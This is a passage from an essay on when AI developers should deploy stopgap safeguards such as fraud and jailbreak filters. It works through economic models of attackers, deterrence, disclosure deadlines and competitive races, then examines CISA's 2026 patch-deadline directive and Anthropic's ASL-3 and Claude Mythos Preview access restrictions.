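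If the estimates are exact, 11 defences are enough, because the twelfth attack costs $26,000, more than the thief can take. The table shows what happens as the estimates become less accurate, for a defender who can invest only once and for one who can add defences after seeing an attack.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending | Later additions allowed: defences bought at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on spending |
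|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender who can add defences later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return because less money is spent defending against attacks that nobody would have tried. At high uncertainty, a defender who can buy defences only at the start buys none. Sunk costs usually favour waiting, but here they make the defender buy more defences at the start when uncertainty is moderate.

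An AI developer can use a simpler version of the same comparison. Suppose a chatbot has five weaknesses that would each cost $200,000 to fix, and the company expects criminals to exploit two of them but can't tell which. Fixing all five in advance costs $1 million. Waiting and fixing only the two that are exploited costs $400,000, plus the harm the criminals do before each fix. Waiting is therefore cheaper if that harm averages less than $300,000 per exploited weakness.

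The strategy fails if the first attack is too severe to absorb. A company that waits to see whether criminals can use its chatbot to disable a payment network could lose $10 billion if they can. The strategy also fails if the company can't see the attacks, as is often the case with chatbot fraud. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, and they note that policymakers may still need to step in when a defender's rational delay harms other people.

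A company can also reduce its uncertainty before anyone attacks. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to security work done before release. Such work gives the defender a better idea of where the weaknesses are and raises the attacker's costs. Testing a filter before launch may therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't find every weakness, because it helps the company decide which to fix first.

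### When attackers give up

In the iterated weakest link, the attacker stops only when every remaining attack costs too much. A company can also discourage attackers by making success less likely or less lasting. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, calculate how much of each it takes. (In a Stackelberg model, one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move.)

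The company moves first and chooses two rates. The discovery rate, m, is how quickly its testers find and close a flaw that nobody has exploited yet. The repair rate, μ (mu), is how quickly it ends a compromise that has already begun. The attacker sees both rates and chooses a search effort, a. With r as the attacker's productivity, the attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m). It then earns v a month until the repair, which takes 1/μ months on average. If c is the cost of a unit of effort, the attacker's expected profit is:

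profit = (v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first small unit of effort raises the chance of winning the race by r/m, and winning is worth v/μ. Searching is therefore not worth starting if vr/(mμ) is no more than c, which rearranges to:

mμ ≥ vr/c

Deterrence depends on the product of the discovery and repair rates, mμ, so a company that doubles its repair rate needs only half the discovery rate to deter the attacker. If mμ is less than θ = vr/c, the attacker searches, and the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

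Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. The next table uses one set of Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative numbers, with a unit of money set to $100,000 and a unit of time to a month. An attacker earns $400,000 a month from a working exploit, and the company loses $800,000 a month. Raising the discovery rate by one per month costs $150,000, and raising the repair rate by the same amount costs $200,000.

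| Plan | Average time to discovery | Average time to repair | Chance of compromise | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing more | 30 days | 30 days | 50% | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cheapest plan overall | 28 days | 18 days | 33% | $140,000 | $163,000 | $303,000 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 13 days | 17 days | 0% | $343,000 | $0 | $343,000 |

Deterrence beats doing nothing, but the company does better to accept a one-in-three chance of compromise and end it quickly. With κ and η as the costs of raising the two rates by one, L as the monthly loss, and m₀ as the discovery rate the company already has, deterrence is the best choice if either of these holds:

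κ ≤ L/(2θ) or η ≤ Lm₀²/(2θ²)

In this example, the company should buy deterrence if a unit of discovery costs at most $100,000 or a unit of repair at most $25,000. At the original prices, it should also do so if a compromise costs at least $1.2 million a month. If a compromise costs the company $800,000 a month and outsiders another $400,000, a company that counts only its own losses will stop short of deterrence, even though deterrence would be better once outsiders' losses are included.

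Cheaper attacks make deterrence harder to achieve and less worth buying. If AI tools halve the cost of searching for flaws, θ doubles, so the company needs twice the product of the two rates, and deterrence is worth buying only if a unit of discovery costs $50,000 or less. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's runs, which used different defence prices and cut the cost of attacks to an eighth of the original, the best plan spent all the new money on repair. That plan reduced the total cost to $410,000, compared with $657,000 for a company that could improve only discovery.

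The attacker in this model chooses its effort once and pays for it upfront, while real attackers can quit halfway. If the attacker instead paid $100,000 a month for each unit of effort and could stop at any time, it would keep searching as long as the expected monthly gain exceeded the monthly cost. Faster discovery would end more searches early, but it would not make starting one unprofitable. With the numbers above, the company could deter the attacker only by repairing compromises within about a week on average. A developer that hopes to discourage attackers should probably give fast repair more weight than it has in the original model.

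Majumdar and Chavan also prove that testing and repair can eventually block every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, testers always have some chance of finding each one, repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. But with 1,000 possible attacks and a 5 percent chance per day of finding each, the proof guarantees a 99 percent chance of full protection only after 231 days, longer than the hypothetical filter's expected life.

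A company needs far fewer tests to close every attack if each repair blocks a whole family of them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each test picks one at random. Finding them all takes about 7,500 tests on average. If the attacks fall into 50 equal families and one repair closes a family, closing them all takes about 225 tests. But if new features and longer conversations keep adding possible attacks, some attack may always be open, even though the company eventually closes each one.

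Replacing a stopgap can easily undo earlier repairs, which is another reason to keep old attacks and test the new filter against them. The tests should also include harmless requests that the filter must let through, because otherwise a filter that refuses everything would pass.

### Deadlines for fixing flaws

Outside researchers who find a flaw often give the software vendor a deadline to fix it, then publish the details. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu model this as a game between the vendor and a public body that sets the deadline. Without a deadline, the vendor usually releases its patch later than is best for society, because users bear much of the harm. A shorter deadline pushes the vendor to patch faster.

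The deadline works only if the vendor would rather meet it than miss it. In an invented example, a jailbreak does $20,000 of harm a day, and the vendor bears a tenth of that. A fix costs $2 million divided by the number of days the vendor spends on it, so a 10-day fix costs $200,000 and a 20-day fix costs $100,000. Publishing the jailbreak would raise the harm to $100,000 a day.

| Deadline | Fix arrives | Harm until the fix | Harm plus cost of the fix |
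|---|---|---|---|
| None | day 32 | $632,000 | $696,000 |
| 10 days | day 14 | $614,000 | $756,000 |
| 15 days | day 15 | $300,000 | $433,000 |

A fix on day 10 would be best for everyone, at $400,000. But a 10-day deadline leads to a worse outcome than no deadline, because the company misses it by four days and criminals use the published method before the fix is ready. The company misses the deadline because finishing on day 10 instead of day 11 would cost it about $18,000 and save it only $10,000, its share of a day's harm after publication. It meets a 15-day deadline exactly. Researchers should therefore base the deadline on how fast they can get the company to work, and they can give less time to a company that bears more of the harm.

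Arora, Telang and Xu extend their model so that the vendor also chooses the patch's quality, and find that a longer deadline doesn't always lead to a better patch, because the vendor may use the extra time to spend less. They also consider users who can protect themselves before the patch arrives, for instance by turning off a vulnerable feature. This allows a shorter deadline, but it can raise total harm because other users can't protect themselves and face attackers who now know how to exploit the flaw.

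### Updates that customers have to install

A filter on the developer's own servers protects everyone as soon as the developer updates it. A business that runs an open-weight model, or buys a filter from a supplier, has to install each update itself. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) studies the same situation with ordinary software. When vendor and customer both follow regular schedules, the total loss is lowest if the customer updates on the vendor's release dates. But each side chooses the schedule that suits its own costs, and the two often don't match.

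If a supplier releases a filter update every 30 days, a customer that installs updates every 45 days wastes some of its installations. The update from day 30 waits 15 days, the one from day 60 waits 30 days, and the one from day 90 goes in at once, for an average of 15 days. A customer that installs updates every 60 days has the same average wait, so the 45-day customer does a third more installations without getting updates any sooner on average.

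In the model, the two sides can fix this if the supplier pays part of the customer's installation and testing costs, which gives the customer a reason to update in step with the releases. Making the supplier liable for damage can't achieve the best outcome by itself unless the schedules already match. One likely reason is that liability shifts some of the loss from a breach to the supplier, so the customer has less reason to install updates promptly. An AI supplier could cover part of the cost by testing each update on the customer's own traffic before asking the customer to switch.

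### The fear of being second

In the models of adoption without rivals, adopters have good reasons to wait for a better technology, but competition can remove those reasons. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, study two firms that can each adopt a new technology at any time and gain by adopting before the other. The threat that the rival will move first pushes them to adopt earlier, until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

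Competition can cut short the testing of a safeguard. In an invented example, two companies are preparing the same chatbot feature, and its filter needs six months of tests. If both finish the tests, each earns $1 million. If one launches first, it earns $1.3 million minus $150,000 for each month of testing it skips, and the other earns $700,000.

At month 6, each company could gain almost $300,000 by launching a day before its rival. Expecting this, the rival would prefer to launch a day before that, and the same reasoning applies to every date back to month 2. In month 2, launching first and launching second are both worth $700,000, so neither company gains by launching earlier. Competition has cost each company $300,000, and the first filter launches with four fewer months of testing. These losses don't include the harm to outsiders from an untested filter.

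Fudenberg and Tirole found that the race doesn't always happen, because two firms can both wait for the later date if the gain from going first is small enough. In the example, if launching first never earned more than $1 million, neither company would have a reason to launch early. They also found that the payoffs to the first and second firms aren't necessarily equal in markets with more than two firms, so a developer with several rivals can't assume that competition will eliminate all the value of waiting.

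Safeguards that slow a product or refuse honest requests create the opposite problem, because the first company to install one may lose customers. If the invented filter also sent $100,000 of profit a month to a rival, the company's own monthly net benefit would fall from $150,000 to $50,000, even if it counted all the harm prevented. Over six months it would earn back only half the installation cost, so the company would wait for its rival to go first, and the rival might do the same. Most of that $100,000 is not lost to society, because the rival gains it. A common start date, whether agreed or required by law, would let both companies install the filter without losing customers to each other. It would also stop criminals from moving to the unprotected chatbot.

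Companies may also underinvest in security even when adopting it loses them no customers. *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024) describes a market in which hackers prefer to attack firms with many customers, which makes large firms less attractive to join. A price cut therefore wins fewer customers than it otherwise would. Better security would remove this effect and intensify price competition, so in the model, firms that compete on price always provide too little security. This is a model result and applies less clearly to free chatbots, but it suggests that customer demand for safety won't by itself lead companies to install enough safeguards.

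### False reassurance

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancels some of the benefit. Users of AI assistants might do something similar. Someone who hears that an assistant has a filter against hidden malicious instructions may give it access to a bank account they would otherwise have withheld.

The invented filter leaves $160,000 of the original $400,000 of monthly harm in place. If no successor is coming, a 31 percent rise in users' exposure is enough to cancel the filter's net value. The larger danger comes after the filter fails, because users who don't know about the failure keep taking the extra risk. Monthly harm then rises to about $524,000, compared with $400,000 if the company had never installed the filter.

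The figures for cars don't carry over to chatbots, so the company should measure its own users' response. During a staged rollout, it can track how the access users grant changes after they learn of the filter, and compare that with the change among other users over the same weeks. The company should tell users what the filter misses, and tell them promptly when the filter stops working.

The developer may also take more risks once a stopgap such as a filter is running. Managers may lift an interim restriction or connect the model to more powerful tools, which makes the product more dangerous if the filter fails. Sometimes this is reasonable, since it lets honest users do more. But the developer should then decide on the filter and the new feature together, and count the harm the feature would do without the filter.

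### When postponing a failure makes it worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take this worry much further. They imagine a rock climber who is 4 feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. An onlooker is certain that she will fall sooner or later. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a minor injury into a possible death. They argue that safety measures may do the same for AI, on four premises:

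1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the outcome to be.
3. One should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure with safety measures than without them.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

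The argument spares many ordinary precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't help anyone build more dangerous instruments.

An optimist can reject the first premise and hold that safeguards will prevent the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a rarer disaster comes later and does more damage. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt it will, because every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or devices, and because near-perfect safety requires ever finer control that destruction doesn't need. They add that even if protection and danger were evenly matched, a brief lapse would be enough for a disaster.

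The argument depends on how certain the later failure is. Suppose a safeguard would delay an AI failure by six months, and the damage from a failure doubles every eight months. The later failure would be about 1.7 times as bad. The safeguard would still lower the expected damage if it created at least a 40 percent chance that the failure never happens, perhaps because a successor arrives in time. If the damage doubled every 4.7 months, the safeguard would need to create a 59 percent chance. A stopgap with no successor in sight may well fall short of that, but one that covers a short gap before a much stronger safeguard could easily exceed it.

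Another reply is to reduce the damage a failure does, which weakens the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures of this kind, but they doubt that these could contain a catastrophe, since some losses can't be undone. They add that mitigation might make the date of failure less predictable, which is harmful if the damage a failure would do grows quickly over time. If that damage doubles every six months, a failure that is equally likely to happen today or in a year does 25 percent more damage on average than one that is certain to happen in six months.

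The strongest objection, to my mind, would be that the argument compares only first failures.

Cappelen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving only the village would make the first successful attack larger, because it would fall on the town, but saving the village is obviously right. They reply that one disaster may affect the next. Losing the village might have led the town to protect itself, and an AI industry without early accidents might attract more money and reach the final disaster sooner. They accept that such cases need careful weighing.

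Whether withholding chalk helps the climber therefore depends on what happens after a low fall. If she gets up and climbs again, withholding it once has only added an injury. It helps only if the fall makes her stop climbing or she never gets any chalk. Early AI failures might similarly slow developers down, and companies sometimes react to a disaster, as Target did when it sped up its security spending after the 2013 breach. But a developer that withholds a safeguard for this reason accepts that people will certainly be harmed, even though other developers may ignore the lesson.

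The argument is weak for recurring harms such as chatbot fraud, because criminals already succeed every day and stopping this month's fraud doesn't make next month's worse. It is stronger for safeguards against rare disasters, especially if the developer uses the safeguard to justify building or releasing a more powerful system.

Cappelen and colleagues also describe help that might be worth giving even to a climber who is bound to fall. Handholds fixed to the rock let her climb higher, and she can also grab them as she falls. Similarly, if a fraud filter is combined with a daily limit on messages per account, the limit still caps losses after criminals have beaten the filter.

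## Making and revising the decision

A developer with a filter ready to ship can't work through models of attackers, rivals and future technology every time. These six steps cover most cases:

1. State the threat and the harm it does each month, including losses that fall on outsiders.
2. Check whether any of the harm is severe and irreversible. If so, restrict the capability until a safeguard is in place.
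3. Estimate the safeguard's life, coverage and costs as ranges, along with the successor's arrival date.
4. Choose full deployment, a pilot, an interim restriction or waiting.
5. Record a review date, a removal test and an owner.
6. Estimate again when the threat or the successor's date changes.

The company checks for irreversible harm before making detailed estimates because the harm may occur before those estimates are finished. If the company later finds that the restriction's burden on honest users outweighs the harm it prevents, it can lift the restriction.

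### What speaks for each choice

Full deployment makes sense when, for most values in the estimated range, the safeguard's benefits before its successor arrives would justify the effort and expense, and the company can quickly withdraw it if it proves faulty. The case is stronger if the safeguard would lose effectiveness over time whether or not it was used.

A pilot makes sense if its result could change the decision and will arrive before much harm has occurred. Otherwise the company should skip it, though a staged rollout may still be worthwhile to limit the damage from faults.

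If the harm is large and no tested filter is ready, an interim restriction is usually the best choice, provided that it cuts harm by a larger percentage than it cuts legitimate use. The restriction may do more damage over time as honest users lose patience and leave, so the company needs a plan for ending it.

Waiting with nothing in place requires the most justification. It can be right when the successor is weeks away and the losses are small and recoverable, or when installing the stopgap would delay something much better. A company might also save a filter for a more dangerous period if the filter loses effectiveness only through exposure to attackers.

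### Finishing the filter example

The hypothetical filter costs $600,000 to install, brings in $150,000 a month and lasts six months on average. With a successor due at month 5, the company would lose about $91,000 by installing it. If the successor can reuse 40 percent of the setup, the company would gain about $149,000 instead, so it should install the filter.

But suppose the same engineers are building the successor, and installing the stopgap delays them by a month. The successor would prevent 90 percent of the $400,000 monthly harm and cost $90,000 a month to run, for a net benefit of $270,000. The company loses that benefit for one month. The stopgap has about a 40 percent chance of still working during the extra month, which recovers about $60,000. The delay therefore costs about $210,000, and the result is about −$61,000. (This assumes that the successor doesn't also last a month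 longer because it started a month later.)

The next table starts from the gain of $149,000 and changes one input at a time. The ranges are invented.

| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | The company should not install if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the stopgap | 60% | 50–70% | below 49% |
| Expected life of the stopgap | 6 months | 3–12 months | below 2.9 months |
| Successor's arrival | month 5 | month 4–9 | before month 3.1 |
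| Share of setup reused | 40% | 0–50% | below 15% |
| Delay to the successor | none | 0–2 months | more than about 3 weeks |

Only reuse and delay can each change the decision alone, so the company should investigate those first. An afternoon with the successor's engineers may be more useful than another month of attack tests. If they think a one-month delay is 50 percent likely, the stopgap is still worth about $44,000 on average. If they think the delay is more than 71 percent likely, the company should either drop the stopgap or hire a contractor to install it. It could pay up to $149,000 extra for a contractor who prevents the delay.

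Several moderately bad estimates can also combine to reverse the decision. With 50 percent coverage, a three-month life and a successor at month 4, the stopgap loses about $117,000 even with 40 percent reuse and no delay.

### What to write down

If the company installs the filter, its record might read as follows:

- **Review dates:** six weeks after launch, and again at month 4, when the engineers should know whether the successor will be on time.
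- **Removal test:** switch the filter off if it prevents less than $90,000 of harm a month for two months in a row and nobody has an affordable repair. At today's level of harm, that means coverage below 22.5 percent. Also remove it once the successor has blocked the same attacks for two weeks.
- **Owner:** the head of fraud prevention, who can switch the filter off and who answers for both the stopgap and the successor.

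One person should be responsible for both the stopgap and its successor. Otherwise, the team that installs the stopgap gets credit for the fraud it stops, while the other team takes the blame if the successor is late.

The company should also redo the calculation if the successor's date changes. Suppose it rejected the filter at the start because it expected no reuse, and a month later the successor slips from month 5 to month 8. A filter that still works is now worth about $20,000, so the company should install it.

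### US deadlines for security patches

On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed how quickly civilian federal agencies must fix security flaws. Its binding directive, *BOD 26-04* (2026), bases each deadline on whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether CISA's catalogue lists the flaw as already exploited, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total or only partial control of the system.

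The full decision table has 16 combinations, which appear in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. They reduce to a few rules:

| Risk factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Known exploitation, alone or with one other factor | 14 days |
| Public exposure, plus either automation or total control | 14 days |
| Public exposure alone | 60 days |
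| Automation, alone or with total control | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or no factor | next major upgrade |

If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the three-day group and it gives them total control, the agency must also check whether someone has broken in.

CISA's four questions are a reasonable substitute for estimating harm in dollars, which it doesn't do. The first three concern the chance of an attack and the fourth concerns its size. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies may also disable a vulnerable system or take it off the internet as an interim restriction. The deadlines depend on the circumstances, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*. If nobody has exploited a flaw yet, but it would let attackers automate a complete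 takeover of a public system, the agency has three days to fix it, or 60 days if it takes the system off the public network. If attackers already exploit the flaw, disconnecting the system doesn't extend the deadline, which makes sense because an intruder may already be inside.

The obvious omission is the harm that patching too quickly can cause. Three days is too short for an agency to learn from other people's problems with a patch, so it has to rely on its own tests, a staged rollout and a quick rollback. For the most dangerous flaws, the short deadline is probably still justified, since each day of waiting adds so much risk. Agencies can ask CISA for help when a patch would cause severe difficulty.

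Critics mostly doubt that agencies can keep up. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines aggressive and almost unrealistic. It also points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch, or those that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The second gap is only partial, because an unlisted flaw still gets a three-day deadline if it has the other three risk factors. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

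CISA responds that agencies can save time on minor flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. This is a good answer to the concern about overloaded staff, though data from one agency is weak evidence.

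Enforcement may be harder. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes a security executive asking who will make sure agencies assess risk properly, given the deep cuts to CISA's staff and budget. SecurityWeek notes that CISA's earlier directive on exploited flaws didn't penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. Agencies don't have to meet the new timelines until 7 December 2026, so there is no record of compliance yet.

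The directive has already led FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, to revise its plans. FedRAMP had intended to make similar rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA's announcement, FedRAMP (2026) brought the deadline forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to March 2027. It also lets providers satisfy the rule with a stopgap instead of a full repair, as long as attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the system.

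### Anthropic's early safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. These safeguards, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are mainly meant to stop people from using a model to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model.

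Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that, under the company's policy, a model needs the stricter protections if it has reached a dangerous level of ability or if the company can't yet show that it is far enough below that level, so uncertainty is enough to require them. Anthropic describes the decision as a precaution taken without knowing that the protections were necessary, and says that acting early let it develop and test them before it depended on them.

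Early deployment fits the procedure well, because the harm would be severe and irreversible. Suppose the safeguards cost $2 million a month in computing and wrong refusals, and would prevent $100 million a month of expected harm if the model really could help someone build such a weapon. They are then worth having if the chance that it can is more than 2 percent. A company that waited for proof would be demanding far too much evidence. (The figures are invented.)

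Anthropic also limited the harm a wrong decision could do by making the filters narrow. They target long, detailed help with weapons rather than single facts anyone can look up. The company expected attackers to find new jailbreaks, so it set up monitoring and a reward programme to detect them, and planned to retrain the filters on similar attacks. It acknowledged that the filters would still block some legitimate requests.

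Anthropic began preparing the stricter protections before it released Opus 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company started early because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold. If it had waited until Opus 4 was ready, it would probably have had to choose between delaying the model and releasing it with weaker safeguards.

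The plan for removal is less satisfactory. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. The announcement gives no date for finishing the tests and doesn't commit the company to act on the result. The lack of a removal date does little harm when a safeguard imposes little burden and the danger is growing, but it could leave users with needless refusals for a long time.

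*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum shortly before the launch, makes the opposite complaint, that the company has retreated from earlier promises. It also stresses that such policies are voluntary. The early activation doesn't refute this criticism, because Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what followed from them. The public therefore had to trust that it would be equally cautious when caution required greater sacrifices.

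### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic temporarily restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it gave access for defensive security work to 11 other large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use for these organisations, $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and a public report within 90 days.

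The time made it possible to find many flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. A flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, would have let criminals run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it.

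Most of the other flaws in open-source software took much longer to close. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November. Both counts include flaws that other Claude models found.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
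| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every patch it could confirm. By November, attackers could download a comparable open-weight model, so the head start had ended for many of these projects.

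These figures probably make the programme look somewhat worse than it was. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Many of the flaws are minor, and some may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent about 3,200 of the reports without an independent check. Companies that repair their own code can move faster than volunteers. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

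But there are too few people to do the repairs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in its May update that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches, so a faster search was of little use to them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Schneier also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the restriction was necessary. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that it didn't change the details.

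The security firm VulnCheck found that Anthropic had reported less than 10 percent of its findings to maintainers, and that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before the company reported them. By November, Anthropic had reported about 13 percent of almost 38,000 candidate flaws. Outside reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 of the candidates, but Anthropic had reported fewer than a third of those.

The restriction also had drawbacks that these counts don't include. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that managed access delays a model's benefits and creates a divide between organisations with access and those without. The first partners were mostly large American firms, while hospitals and water utilities often have old systems and few security staff. They support managed access but argue that the time it provides will be wasted unless somebody decides whom to help first, turns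 the models into usable tools and gets those tools to the people who need them.

Restricting the model was a sound decision under the procedure. The possible harm was severe, the safeguards weren't ready, and defenders could use the model in the meantime. The company could have done more to match the rate at which flaws were found to the rate at which maintainers could fix them, perhaps by spending more of the $104 million on maintainers' time.

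The release condition was vague because neither the April announcement nor the May update gave outsiders a test for when safeguards were strong enough. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for a model of this class. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with new safeguards. Those safeguards may well have justified the change, but the lack of a test made it harder to tell whether safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

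Anthropic revised the arrangement again in October, replacing the single group of partners with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply for the level that suits their work. This is a sensible way to end a temporary restriction when some of the danger remains.

### How the process goes wrong

Some stopgaps outlive their usefulness because nobody gets credit for removing them. If the hypothetical filter fails and the company leaves it running for two months, the company wastes $180,000, more than the filter's expected gain. A warning sign is that staff can explain why the company installed a filter but not what it prevented last month. If a filter guards against mild harms, the company can set it to expire unless its owner renews it. If it guards against severe harms, it should stay on until someone has shown that removing it is safe.

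A successor whose completion date keeps slipping causes the opposite problem. Suppose its engineers always expect to finish in five months. With no reuse, installing the stopgap looks like a $91,000 loss at every review, so the company never does it. After a year of this, the company would have been $178,000 better off, on average, if it had installed the stopgap at the start. It should therefore keep every past forecast and compare it with what happened. If the date has slipped by two months at each of the last three reviews, the next forecast should allow for another slip. The ski-rental rule is a useful backstop because it would have the company install the stopgap after four months of waiting.

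Metrics such as the number of blocked messages can hide a filter's failure for months. A criminal who tries 20 wordings and succeeds with the last one adds 19 blocks to the count, although the filter hasn't prevented the fraud. A rising count may also mean that the filter is refusing more honest users. A count that rises while victims' losses stay the same is a sign of failure. The company should trace a sample of frauds back to the messages that caused them, and use block counts only to plan staffing.

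Glasswing shows a similar gap between the work done and the protection it provides. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable sign of impact than confirmed flaws, but warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. The number of attacks prevented is unknown.

Waiting without a set date is harder to notice because at each meeting the team only agrees to return to the question when it knows more. A condition such as "when the filter is good enough" has the same problem unless it comes with a test and a date for running it.

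### Preparing to act later

A company that decides to wait can still build the logging, train reviewers and test the switch that restricts a feature, so that it can respond quickly if the threat appears. Suppose this preparation costs $60,000 and shortens the response from three months to two weeks. If the filter would be worth $150,000 a month once the threat appears, starting it two and a half months earlier is worth $375,000. With a 30 percent chance that the threat appears, the preparation is worth $112,500 on average, almost twice its cost.

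Preparation is also useful when forecasts differ. One manager may expect the threat this year and another may expect it never to arrive. If preparation is worthwhile at a 16 percent chance, both can support it as long as they put the chance at least that high. Similarly, Anthropic could begin work on ASL-3 early without knowing which model would cross the threshold.

The main objection is that a company may move the trigger once a model reaches it. Suppose the company promises to restrict any model that completes at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. The next model completes 55 percent, a rival is about to launch, and managers decide that the tasks were too easy and the limit should be 70 percent. If the company has only a 50 percent chance of keeping its promise, the preparation in the example is worth about $56,000, less than it costs. The promise may also do harm if regulators or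 customers relied on it and took fewer precautions.

A company may have good reason to change a trigger, for example if early tests turn out to measure the wrong thing. FedRAMP was right to change its date when the threat grew. A company can allow such changes by applying a stricter trigger immediately but a looser one only from the next model onwards, so that the old limit still applies to the result managers already have. It should publish both versions with its reasons, and let an outside evaluator see the test results before it decides. If publishing the exact trigger would help attackers, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of the text, as Anthropic does with unpatched flaws, and reveal the text later.

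These rules make it harder to move a trigger quietly, but a company can still break a voluntary promise in public. When the harm would be severe and fall mainly on outsiders, a law or a contract with penalties protects them better than the company's own review date.
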